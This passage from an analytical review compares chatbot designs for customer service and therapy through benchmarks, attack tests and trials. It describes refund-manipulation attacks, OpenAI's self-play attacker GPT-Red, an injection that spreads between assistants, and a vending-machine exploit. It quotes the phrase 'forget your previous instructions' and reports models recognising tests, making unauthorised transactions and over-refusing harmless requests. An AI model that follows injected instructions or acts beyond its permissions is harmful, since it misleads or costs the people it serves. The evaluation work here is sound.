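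ToolGuard lowers the overall success rate on single runs from 0.640 to 0.575 but raises pass^4 from 0.460 to 0.520. Pass^4 rises because refusals become more consistent, while many of the lost successes were occasional ones that didn't count towards it. A chatbot that refused every request could score up to 0.48 on pass^4, slightly more than GPT-5.4 alone, so it's better to look at forbidden and permitted changes separately.

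Whether it is worse to refuse a permitted change or to allow a forbidden one depends on the business. If the chatbot wrongly refuses a change, the customer can be passed to a member of staff, whereas the airline may never recover money from a refund it shouldn't have given. PolicyGuard stopped every forbidden change in these runs without reducing the permitted ones, so a checker can be safe without the losses seen with ToolGuard. The comparison is a little unfair to ToolGuard, because Kang and colleagues used its guards as released, and a real airline could correct the ones that block too much. Kang and colleagues also designed both of the checkers that ToolGuard was compared with.

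### Right outcomes by the wrong process

Checking the final database can't detect a missing disclosure or a skipped step. A false pass is a run that reaches the right result but breaks a required rule in the process. Yu and colleagues built CXBench, published in October 2026, to count false passes.

CXBench has 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Its 53 requirements come from regulations and institutional procedures, and each is linked to evidence in the conversation. Code checks things like the order of steps, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges what the chatbot told the customer. Seven models attempted each task once, for a total of 840 runs.

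The chatbots reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs but followed the required process as well in only 13.8%, so four in five correct outcomes were false passes. The gap was widest in banking, where they reached the right outcome in 94.3% of runs and also followed the process in 5.7%. Judging by outcomes alone would also hide differences between models. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 also followed the process in 21.7% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 13.3%. GPT-5.4 did both in 20.8% of runs, and the much older GPT-4o-mini in 2.5%.

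These figures are less alarming than they look, partly because a run fails if it breaks any requirement, however minor. Even a fairly careful chatbot will therefore fail often. For example, a chatbot that met each of ten independent requirements 82% of the time would meet all ten in about 14% of runs. Some requirements also have no legal force. In insurance tasks, the chatbot has to read the policy summary before checking whether the caller may report a claim. This order comes from an institution's own workflow, and 47 of the 466 false passes involved breaking it. The chatbots received policy instructions but not the full grading specification, so some may have failed because an instruction was unclear.

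Other failures are real. In one insurance run, the chatbot prepared a review of a written-off vehicle, corrected its draft and got the customer's confirmation. Although the final record was exactly right, the chatbot had never checked that the caller had authority to report the claim, and it did not properly repeat the required notices after the correction.

The result depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, since 329 of the false passes were counted as failures on its verdict alone. A software-engineering expert reviewed 120 conversations by one of the models and agreed with the judge on 88.3% of them, but a judge that failed every conversation would have agreed with the expert on 77.5%. The judge's errors were mostly lenient, however. The expert rejected ten of the 33 conversations the judge passed and would have passed four of the 87 it failed.

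So, at least for that model, a more accurate judge would probably have found more violations. The evidence is fairly weak because it rests on one expert who was not a lawyer, and the team had used the same conversations to refine the judge. When Yu and colleagues gave 720 of the conversations to a newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, the share that passed both checks rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%. The two judges gave similar results overall, though they could share the same mistakes.

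In all 840 runs, fixed code submitted the final request only after the customer had confirmed it, but the false passes still occurred. When Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 submit requests directly, it met the other requirements about as well.

Their account of this comparison is confusing. They write that they reran neither the chatbot nor the customer, but they count 77 correct outcomes under code control and 81 under direct submission. The same program checking the same conversations should give the same total. They may have compared two separate sets of conversations, which would test direct submission better than rescoring old ones.

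Kang and colleagues also checked 160 telecoms runs of each design for skipped steps. Two team members independently listed the steps each task required, in order, then agreed on a final list.

| Telecoms runs, out of 160 | Right outcome | Right outcome and every required step |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79 | 28 |
| With PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| Flow chart in the prompt | 78 | 63 |
| With PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

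PolicyGuide did best on both measures, although 52 of its 142 right outcomes were false passes. The flow chart in the prompt also looks better here than on pass^4. It more than doubled the number of problems the chatbot solved by the proper procedure, though it didn't increase the total solved. For a bank that already gets good outcomes and worries about its regulator, the flow chart may be the cheaper improvement.

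A rule-based chatbot should do well on this kind of requirement. Its flow can place a required notice just before the confirmation question, so the notice will appear in every conversation that reaches that point. But none of JourneyBench, CXBench and the tests by Kang's team included a rule-based chatbot, so they did not measure how many customers would get that far with one.

### A treatment protocol rated by clinicians

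In some conversations, there is no database to check and what matters is the quality of the process. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that delivers behavioural activation, a treatment in which people with depression plan activities that may improve their mood. The team turned the script of Cady, a rule-based chatbot, into a long system prompt for GPT-4o. In early trials, the chatbot followed the treatment less closely when it had more conversational freedom, so the team made it go through seven phases in a fixed order.

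GPT-4o also simulated the patients. The team based them on case descriptions from psychotherapy training and varied traits such as the severity of their depression and their attitude to chatbots. Ten clinicians, eight of them still in training, rated 48 complete sessions on a 14-part scale designed for human therapists. Each part is scored from 0 to 6, and a 3 counts as satisfactory.

The average score was 4.03, and 13 of the 14 parts scored above 3. The chatbot was best at assessing mood and planning activities, where the prompt could specify what to do. It was worst at explaining why rewards help (2.92), and it often accepted patients' suggestions without checking whether they were suitable. For example, when one patient suggested an evening nap as an activity, the chatbot added it to the plan.

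The team counted completed phases using markers that the chatbot itself wrote as it moved from phase to phase. By that count, the chatbot completed all seven phases in every session. But in two sessions, the patient kept asking general questions or doubting that the plan would work, and the treatment turned into a loose series of questions and answers. The clinicians gave both sessions low ratings.

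Only one clinician rated each session in the main results. When another therapist re-rated 18 of the sessions, the two average scores differed by a mean of 0.68 points, so small differences between sessions mean little. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the language model delivered the treatment better than Cady's original script, or how either compares with a therapist.

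The clinicians gave the simulated patients 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and only 1.23 for difficulty. One pointed out that real patients usually begin by saying they can't think of any activities, while the simulated ones readily suggested some. The chatbot's messages scored 5.90 for safety, but that score doesn't cover the most important case, a patient who explicitly mentions suicidal thoughts. The team had given the severely depressed patients such thoughts, but none mentioned them explicitly, so the chatbot never had to use its crisis instructions.

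### What simulated customers leave out

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in the 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The chatbot succeeded more often with the simulated customers, which were more cooperative and more alike in style. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the chatbot made a mistake they quietly tried something else, whereas people were more likely to object.

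The team combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour, scoring each feature by taking the rate for people and the rate for the simulated customer, then dividing twice the smaller rate by their sum. For instance, if people complained in 20% of their messages and a simulated customer in 5%, the simulated customer would score 2 × 5 / 25, or 40 out of 100, on complaints. The best simulated customer scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

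The effect on success rates was smaller than the difference in behaviour, at least for some models. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared success rates at each level. With GPT-4o as the customer, the rates differed from those with people by an average of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 8 between two groups of people. With GPT-5.1, the difference was about 17 points, so switching to a newer customer model may make test results less realistic.

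*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that τ-bench results depend on the model that plays the customer. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such methods, the same study found that simulated customers imitate some demographic groups and dialects less accurately than others. A bank could therefore get good test results and still serve some of its customers badly.

One possible remedy is to simulate customers with a model trained on real users' messages. The survey describes work by Naous and colleagues in which chatbots did substantially worse with such simulated customers. But a more difficult customer isn't always more realistic. UserLM-8B, one of the models trained this way, scored only 62.0 on the index Zhou and colleagues used, well below the best general-purpose model.

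A simulated customer may behave plausibly but still not follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the customer separately from the chatbot and finds that the customer's most common failure has almost no visible effect on the chatbot's score, so someone who looks only at that score would not know the test had gone wrong.

The effect on comparisons between designs is unclear. If simulated customers inflate every chatbot's score equally, the rankings will still hold. But customers who state everything clearly at the start rarely correct themselves or change the subject, which is when a rigid flow has the most trouble. The tests may therefore favour designs that keep the chatbot to a fixed order of steps.

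People who play customers for a study also differ from real customers. The participants Zhou and colleagues recruited followed a script about somebody else's flight and had nothing of their own at stake, so they had no reason to panic about a missing payment or try to trick the chatbot.

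## Attack tests on prompt-driven and hybrid chatbots

In an attack test, a person or a program tries to make the chatbot misbehave. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve their aim. For many companies, the most likely attacker is a customer who wants a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

### Customers seeking undeserved refunds

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, put together 100 messages in which a customer tries to get a refund or another concession that the company's rules forbid. The messages cover ten service scenarios, each from a different sector. Five language models each received every message with its scenario and wrote one reply to it. Two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored every reply from 0 to 5, with higher scores for replies that gave the attacker more of what they wanted. Zhang counted a score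 of 4 or 5 as a success and adjusted the models' success rates for differences between sectors and judges.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9% to 31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1% to 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2% to 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7% to 12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9% to 10.7% |

The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats the two judges' scores for the same reply as independent. Even so, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-4o is the older and weaker model, so a newer model is not necessarily harder to persuade.

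Attack success varied more by sector than by model. Attacks succeeded in about 56% of the airline tests and 28% of the hotel front desk tests. The rates were 13% to 17% for the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline, and 2% to 6% for housing, healthcare and second-hand sales. Each sector has only one scenario and about ten messages, so these results don't show that airlines are especially easy to cheat. A loosely worded rule in the airline scenario could account for much of its rate. Zhang likewise limits the ranking to these ten scenarios.

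Zhang also reports that both judges ranked five types of attack in the same order, from about 10% success to about 26%. However, the two orders could not have differed, because the statistical model behind the ranking gives each judge one fixed adjustment that applies to every type of attack. Comparing the judges' raw scores would give better evidence of agreement.

The main limit is that the test stopped after the first reply and gave the models no tools. A chatbot that promised a refund could not issue one, and in a real company the refund tool might have rejected the request. A chatbot that could look up the booking might also have found that the customer's story was false. But real customers can keep arguing, and some will succeed after their first message fails. The rates measure how readily a model makes an improper promise and could be well above or below the rate at which a company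 would lose money.

### OpenAI's figures for newer models

Newer models do far better in OpenAI's own tests. The company attacks them with GPT-Red, a language model that it trained for this purpose and does not release. In the direct tests, GPT-Red writes a user's message, and in the indirect tests, it controls something that the tested model reads through a tool. In both, it controls only one message in the final attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of times GPT-Red queried the tested model.

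| Model | Direct attacks resisted | Indirect attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | 99.99% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October 2026) | 99.79% | 95.80% |

The figures for Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Those for the October models are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported in two news articles. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) takes the indirect injection scores from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's document. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, written for a Chinese financial news site, gives the same scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers the safety of its newer model, GPT-6.2.

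The choice of model matters a good deal for a chatbot that reads text from strangers. GPT-6 Sol failed about fourteen times as often as Astra on indirect attacks, although the two tied on direct ones. Newer models have not always scored better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna failed 2.94% of the time on indirect attacks, whereas its successor, GPT-6 Luna, failed 4.20% of the time. Either the newer Luna is worse at resisting these attacks or OpenAI made the test harder in between.

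The direct tests measure whether a user can override a higher-ranking instruction. Like the emailed request for a travel refund, a customer's lie about why they missed a flight may not override any instruction. Zhang's customers and OpenAI's attacker therefore test partly different weaknesses, and a direct score of 99.99% does not mean that one dishonest customer in 10,000 gets an undeserved refund.

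Repeated attempts make a successful attack more likely here too. GPT-6 Sol resists 97.13% of indirect attacks, so 2.87% succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 25 would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9713²⁵). Against Astra, where 0.21% of attempts succeed, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance. In the bank example, each attempt might cost no more than a one-cent payment with a note attached.

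Real attempts are not independent, so the 52% estimate can be too high or too low. If a model always followed a hidden instruction in 2.87% of situations and never in the rest, its average score would be the same, but someone who tried the same attack 25 times in one situation would still have only a 2.87% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 52%.

Measuring repeated attempts directly is better. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, did this for Astra with 1,810 indirect attacks selected from its testing events earlier in 2026. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker making 15 attempts per scenario would have an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra with safeguards on, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

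This is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than OpenAI found with GPT-Red. Astra's failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect attacks was about one eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If Gray Swan's attempts were independent, its figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, a reduction of only about 3.5 times. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI also trains the models on GPT-Red's attacks, so they already know the attacker's habits even when the test situations are new. OpenAI did not train the attackers a bank faces, so Gray Swan's outside test is probably the better guide for a bank, even though much of it covers tasks that a bank's chatbot would never do.

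### Fixed tests and attackers that adapt

Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. For example, according to OpenAI's own records, before GPT-Red it relied on two fixed collections of attacks, one delivered through connected apps and a harder one delivered through search results and function calls.

| Share of fixed attacks resisted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
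|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected apps | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | not given | 91.0% |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score in the first row, but OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. The score was accurate for the attacks tested but was a poor predictor of resistance to new ones. OpenAI has now dropped both collections because recent models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

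GPT-Red works by trial and error. It sends an attack, reads the response and revises the attack. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve together:

1. GPT-Red receives a scenario, the part of it that it controls and a definition of success.
2. It attacks one of several defending models.
3. It earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the task it was originally given.
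4. Training adjusts both sides, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the old ones stop working.

OpenAI had human testers and an automated attacker, GPT-Red, attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't been trained on. The human testers found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%, so relying on human testers alone would have made GPT-5.1 seem much safer than it was. The published account doesn't give the number of attempts on each side. GPT-Red could presumably make many more, but that advantage is a fair part of the comparison because real attackers can use programs too.

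GPT-Red also attacked a working AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised against a simulated copy whose tool calls it could see, then used the finished attack on the real machine. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the machine order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. When an attacker practises on a copy, the real system may receive only the attempt that works, in which case a bank that watches for repeated failures would get no warning.

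GPT-Red did not get below the system's minimum price of $0.50, but that minimum was far too low for a $100 item. A fixed rule tying each price to the item's cost would have prevented the loss, whatever the model did. Cancelling another customer's order was apparently possible because the system lacked an access check, a familiar flaw that ordinary code can fix. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the machine's makers and wrote that new safeguards were being tested.

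Training against such attacks helps, though unevenly. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says it works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no exact figure, so the rate could be far above the model's 0.05% average. An attacker can succeed with one type of attack that works fairly often, even if the average success rate across many types is low.

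Automated testing has also found attacks that can spread between assistants. Cross describes simulated tests by OpenAI in which some injections made an assistant pursue the attacker's goal and also copy the injection into the emails, files and messages it produced. Any other assistant that read these might be affected. The risk is small for a chatbot that only talks to one customer at a time, but one that writes notes for other AI systems could pass an attack on.

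### Comparing designs under attack

Most of these tests compare models rather than chatbot designs. The few available comparisons of designs are small or come from a company with a product to sell.

Kang and colleagues tested their two checkers, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide, against simulated customers who made persuasive false claims to obtain changes that an airline's policy forbids. The chatbot used GPT-5.4 in every case and faced 20 tasks four times, for 80 runs per design. Attacks succeeded in 16 runs (20.0%) with the model alone, 10 (12.5%) with PolicyGuard and 7 (8.7%) with PolicyGuide.

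Seven attacks succeeded with PolicyGuide and ten with PolicyGuard, which is too close to rank the two checkers. The difference between 7 with PolicyGuide and 16 with no checker is more convincing, but it rests on only 20 tasks. Kang and colleagues correctly report that PolicyGuide prevented 91.3% of the attacks, but the model prevented 80% without a checker. They suggest that PolicyGuide does well because it accepts facts about eligibility only when a tool has confirmed them. PolicyGuard has the same rule, so this may explain why both checkers helped, but not any difference between them.

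The simulated customers argued with the chatbot but were not designed to defeat either checker. Kang and colleagues say that attackers who adapt would need separate tests. Such attackers might well reverse the ranking of the two checkers, because PolicyGuide lets a blocked call through if the model repeats it, whereas PolicyGuard checks every call that would change a record.

Lakera, an AI security company, ran the most direct comparison of a hybrid and a prompt-driven chatbot, and Rasa published the results in October 2025. Lakera tested two versions of a chatbot that recommends cars, checks their availability and works out whether a customer qualifies for a loan. One version used Rasa's hybrid system and the other was driven by a prompt. Lakera tried to extract hidden information, override instructions, insert harmful content into replies and make the service unavailable.

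Goerz (2025) reports in *Rasa Agent Significantly Outperforms Prompt-Based LLM in Security Test* that Rasa's version did better than the prompt-driven version in every category. The prompt-driven version revealed its instructions and an entire conversation history, produced hate speech and sometimes stalled for up to 45 seconds. Rasa's version produced no unsafe content and contained most of the attacks. Its remaining weaknesses were minor and included changes to its wording through the rephraser, an optional model that rewrites templates.

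One would expect this pattern from the designs. Rasa points out that customers can turn the rephraser off, but Lakera did not test the system with it off.

The size of the advantage is much less certain. Goerz's article summarises Lakera's report without giving the number of attacks or the success rates. It also doesn't name the model behind the losing chatbot or describe any defences it had. A remark about the dangers of "LLMs without any guardrails" suggests that the chatbot may have had none. A competent bank would add at least some and would keep secrets out of the prompt, so the test may have compared a finished chatbot with one that wasn't ready for deployment.

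Most of the failures Goerz lists for the prompt-driven version are things it wrote or revealed. They do not include approving a loan for somebody who didn't qualify, which would worry a lender most. The two designs might differ less in how often they made that mistake if the same code behind the tools decided who qualified. A more useful test would give both chatbots the same model, tools and login checks, then count harmful actions separately from embarrassing statements.

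### Refusing honest customers

A chatbot that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of how often the chatbot refuses honest customers. Zhang's test contained only hostile messages, so a model could have done well by treating every message as an attack.

Honest customers far outnumber attackers in most services, so even a small rate of mistaken refusals affects many of them. Suppose one message in 1,000 is hostile and a chatbot wrongly refuses 1% of the honest ones. In 100,000 messages, it would refuse 999 honest requests to stop at most 100 attacks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each attack could do. It would make no sense for a museum's chatbot, but it might for one that handles large money transfers, if staff can quickly help the people it refuses.

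OpenAI tries to avoid this problem in training by rewarding the models GPT-Red attacks both for resisting the attack and for finishing their original task, so a model that refuses everything earns only part of the reward. The company says that tests for unnecessary refusals showed no loss of ability, but it gives no refusal rate alongside the attack figures, and a bank would need both numbers to choose between models.

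OpenAI does publish such numbers for questions about biology, where its models are trained to refuse dangerous requests. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3% of the most dangerous requests safely and refused about 1.1% of harmless ones. Astra handled 99.8% of the dangerous requests safely but refused 2.2% of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Sol matched Astra on the dangerous requests and refused 3.6% of the harmless ones. Greater safety in one area can therefore come with more refusals of harmless requests there. However, these models weren't answering customers, and in broader tests OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors.

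A model can also misclassify an ordinary difficulty as an attack. 鲍 reports that OpenAI observed its newer models sometimes classifying obstacles in a test as prompt injections. A bank's chatbot that made a similar mistake might ignore a genuine error message from the payment system, or treat a customer who pastes in a letter from their landlord as an attacker.

Checks on actions can reduce attacks without this drawback, but don't always. PolicyGuide also helped GPT-5.4 complete more of the permitted airline changes, whereas CaMeL left most legitimate tasks unfinished. The effect on honest customers seems to depend more on which check is used than on how strict it is.

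A chatbot can often check with the user instead of obeying or refusing a suspicious request. OpenAI tested dots, its always-on assistants based on Astra, with inboxes containing both honest and hostile emails. In the runs the testers inspected, the assistants commonly set suspicious requests aside and told the user or asked what to do. If the sender is honest, their request is delayed and the user has one more question to read. Checking works less well for a customer's own request, because the person asked to approve it may be the one lying.

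### What an attack test can establish

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. GPT-Red had to change only one price to show the vending machine's makers that they had a problem. A test in which no attack succeeds is harder to interpret, as with OpenAI's tests of dots.

Each of 100 simulated inboxes received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email in response to the assistant's behaviour. All 2,638 valid attempts, across 100 separate series, failed.

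If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is a reasonable upper limit for the true rate. For 2,638 attempts, the limit is about 0.11%. But attempts within a series build on one another, so it may be fairer to count the 100 series instead. The limit on an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is then about 3%. The 100 inboxes give the same limit for the success rate per inbox. That is a good result, but a 3% rate could still mean many successful attacks on a service with a million users.

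The limit also applies only to attackers like the one in the test. OpenAI also had people attack dots, and their early attempts exposed weaknesses in how the assistants handled sensitive information and asked for approval. OpenAI changed the instructions on approval and retested some of the scenarios, and the same failures did not recur. It says it is still addressing known vulnerabilities. A perfect record against GPT-Red therefore did not rule out weaknesses that people could find.

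Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs in Astra's written reasoning that it recognised a test in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic the simulation was based on. Nobody has shown that this affects the injection scores. If it does, the scores are probably too good, because a model that expects an attack should resist it better.

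Most of the published figures describe a model in its developer's test environment, but a bank's chatbot has different instructions, tools and data. The bank can learn more by attacking its own complete system, preferably a copy with invented accounts, and recording what each successful attack obtained. A success rate alone may not show how serious the attacks were, because it counts a rude sentence and an emptied account equally.

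Finally, attack tests don't measure the mistakes a chatbot makes without an attacker. OpenAI also gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and in 7.4% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask for confirmation. Astra's rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke errors, so the rates in normal use should be much lower. But even with the policy, Astra's rate was about twenty times its failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect attacks.

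## Controlled experiments with people

To find out whether people are better off with the more flexible design, researchers usually assign them at random to different versions of a chatbot and compare the results. Attack tests and tests with simulated customers can't show this. They measure how often a chatbot goes wrong, and simulated customers are a poor guide to satisfaction because they complain less than real ones. Most of the experiments described here come from health, where researchers routinely test treatments by random assignment, and most are small.

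### Woebot with and without generated text

Woebot is a chatbot for people with low mood or anxiety. It uses exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to question their negative thoughts. In October 2023 its maker, Woebot Health, recruited 160 American adults for a two-week trial, none of whom had used Woebot before. Of the 160, 81 got a version with text from a language model and the other 79 got a rule-based version (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*).

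Both versions took users through the same steps. Woebot asked how the user felt and why. If the user felt bad, it asked about the problem, restated it and checked the restatement with the user. It then offered an exercise for challenging negative thoughts. Users in a good mood wrote down three things they were grateful for. The version with the language model was a hybrid, because the model wrote text within these steps and nobody had an open conversation with it.

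The hybrid version handled each typed message as follows:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or others. If it found any, the message did not go to the language model, and the app offered a list of helplines.
2. Another classifier checked that the message was on topic. Gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions" led back to the exercise.
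3. The language model received the message with a short set of rules. It was not to diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's own words. A content filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, screened both the prompt and the reply.
4. Code checked that the reply had the required format and contained no banned words. Only then did the user see it.

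Only the last check is fixed code, and the others can fail on an unfamiliar message. But the model only wrote text, so the worst a successful injection could have produced was a bad reply, though that can be serious in a mental health app.

| Outcome (averages, except the third row) | Generated text | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with Woebot at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
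| Problems that users agreed Woebot had understood | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

Campellone and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance because their sample was too small to detect modest ones. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95% interval for the difference in satisfaction from about 2.4 points in favour of the rule-based version to 1.4 points in favour of generated text. The standard deviation of the scores was about 6 points. Generated text is therefore unlikely to have made users much more satisfied, but a small benefit or a small loss is quite possible.

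The difference in understanding is much too large to be plausibly due to chance. The rule-based version had to classify each problem before restating it, so it had the same trouble with unexpected messages as a bank's intent classifier. The language model could restate almost anything. When one user reported a stressful day and feeling depressed, Woebot replied that the stress seemed to have left the user feeling down and asked if that was right. The user answered "pretty much".

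People can easily agree with a close paraphrase of what they have just said. ELIZA also repeated people's words back to them without understanding the problem. The 98% figure therefore shows that the model seldom misread people, which is valuable, but not that it had any insight into their difficulties.

Better understanding of users' problems also had little chance to improve the rest of the session. The trial version of Woebot had only one exercise for people who felt bad, so they all got the same one, however accurately it had interpreted their problems. Misinterpretations would have mattered more if there had been twenty exercises to choose from.

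The rule-based group had about two more sessions per person. That gap is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence when a trial compares several outcomes. It is also hard to interpret, since people may have returned because they liked the chatbot or because they hadn't got what they wanted the first time. Sessions were about equally long in both groups (roughly 25 exchanges with generated text and 27 without), so the rule-based group's extra exchanges came mostly from extra sessions.

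Users don't seem to have noticed which version they had. When the researchers asked them to guess, 66% of the group with generated text were right, compared with 34% of the rule-based group. If everyone had to pick one of the two, about two-thirds of each group guessed generated text, which is no better than chance.

### No broken rules in 2,207 replies

After the trial, two members of the team read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. By the 3/*n* rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.14% per reply. However, the replies came from only 81 people, and one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If the rule is applied to people instead of replies, up to about 3.7% of users could receive at least one forbidden reply in two weeks.

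Those limits apply only to users like the ones in the trial. The trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a plan or intention to attempt it, and nobody was systematically trying to break the chatbot. A company offering the same product to the public would encounter both people at risk of suicide and people trying to break the chatbot.

The result also depends on which rules the team checked. When a user said only that they felt hungover, a reply about drinking suggested "that can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply broke none of the listed rules, although few therapists would say it. In another session, Woebot gave three replies in Spanish after a user wrote a word of Spanish. In their results, Campellone and colleagues list these replies as undesired behaviour rather than failures, but they call them a guardrail break when they discuss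 the trial's limits.

All the authors worked for Woebot Health, and the same team judged the replies. The company clearly stood to gain from showing that its guardrails worked, though less from finding that generated text did not change satisfaction. The main model, text-davinci-003, is also long outdated. A current model would probably have avoided the remark about hangovers, but it might not have raised satisfaction, since users already felt that the old one had understood them 98% of the time.

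### Preferred wording and unchanged diets

Two weeks may be too short for a better conversation to affect anything else. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, ran a seven-week trial of a diet chatbot and measured what people ate. The chatbot read each person's food diary and commented on it, for example by comparing the calories in two weeks. Of the 87 people who started, 81 finished, in three groups:

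- 26 people got the rule-based chatbot, with comments from templates.
- 27 people got the same comments after a language model had rephrased them.
- 28 people got the rephrased comments and could also ask for counselling from a second model, which responded to problems such as eating under stress.

In an earlier test, twenty crowd workers compared pairs of messages. They preferred the rephrased one about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. But the trial found no consistent benefit for diet, mood or use of the chatbot. Li and colleagues compared each pair of groups on eleven measures, making 33 comparisons. Two differences passed the usual 5% test for significance, but one or two would be expected to pass even if none of the differences were real.

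One of the two findings concerned carbohydrates. The other was that people with counselling used the chatbot on more days than the rule-based group, which is unsurprising because the chatbot offered them counselling every Friday. In all three groups, people sent fewer than half as many messages in the last week as in the first, even though they received vouchers for taking part.

The crowd workers' only task was to compare two wordings side by side. Someone on a diet sees one message and mainly wants to know how much they ate, so smoother wording, which adds no information about their food, probably matters less to them.

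The language models also didn't improve the chatbot's main weakness, understanding requests, because a conventional Rasa pipeline interpreted the messages in all three groups. It often failed on typing errors and unusual date formats. About a third of the rule-based group complained about this, compared with half or more of each of the other groups. A chatbot that writes fluently may encourage people to type more freely than it can handle, but the groups were so small that the difference in complaints could be due to chance.

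Some participants liked the supportive tone of the counselling, while others found the advice generic. One objected that a reply about snacking as a source of energy could encourage bad habits. The counselling model never used the food diary, so it couldn't connect a person's worries with what they had eaten. Both models were small, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might have done better. They rejected an unrestricted chatbot as too dangerous for the trial, so we can infer little from the result about how well such a chatbot would work.

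### A more believable virtual child

In *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025), a language model helped with interpretation as well as wording. The experiment used Lilobot, a chatbot that plays a bullied child so that new volunteers at a children's helpline can practise. Lilobot tracks what the child believes and wants. If a trainee asks how the bullying makes the child feel, for instance, the child's trust in the trainee rises, and the software chooses a matching reply. Trainees are supposed to follow a five-phase method, from building rapport to closing the conversation, and the child may leave if they don't.

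The rule-based version matches each message to an intent and picks one of four prepared replies. If it recognises no intent, it replies with the child's current goal, such as "I want you to call my school", which can sound strange after an unrelated question. In the hybrid version, a language model identifies the intent and writes a new reply in the style of the four prepared ones. If no intent fits, it writes a reply from the child's point of view without examples. Fixed code still controls the child's beliefs and goals.

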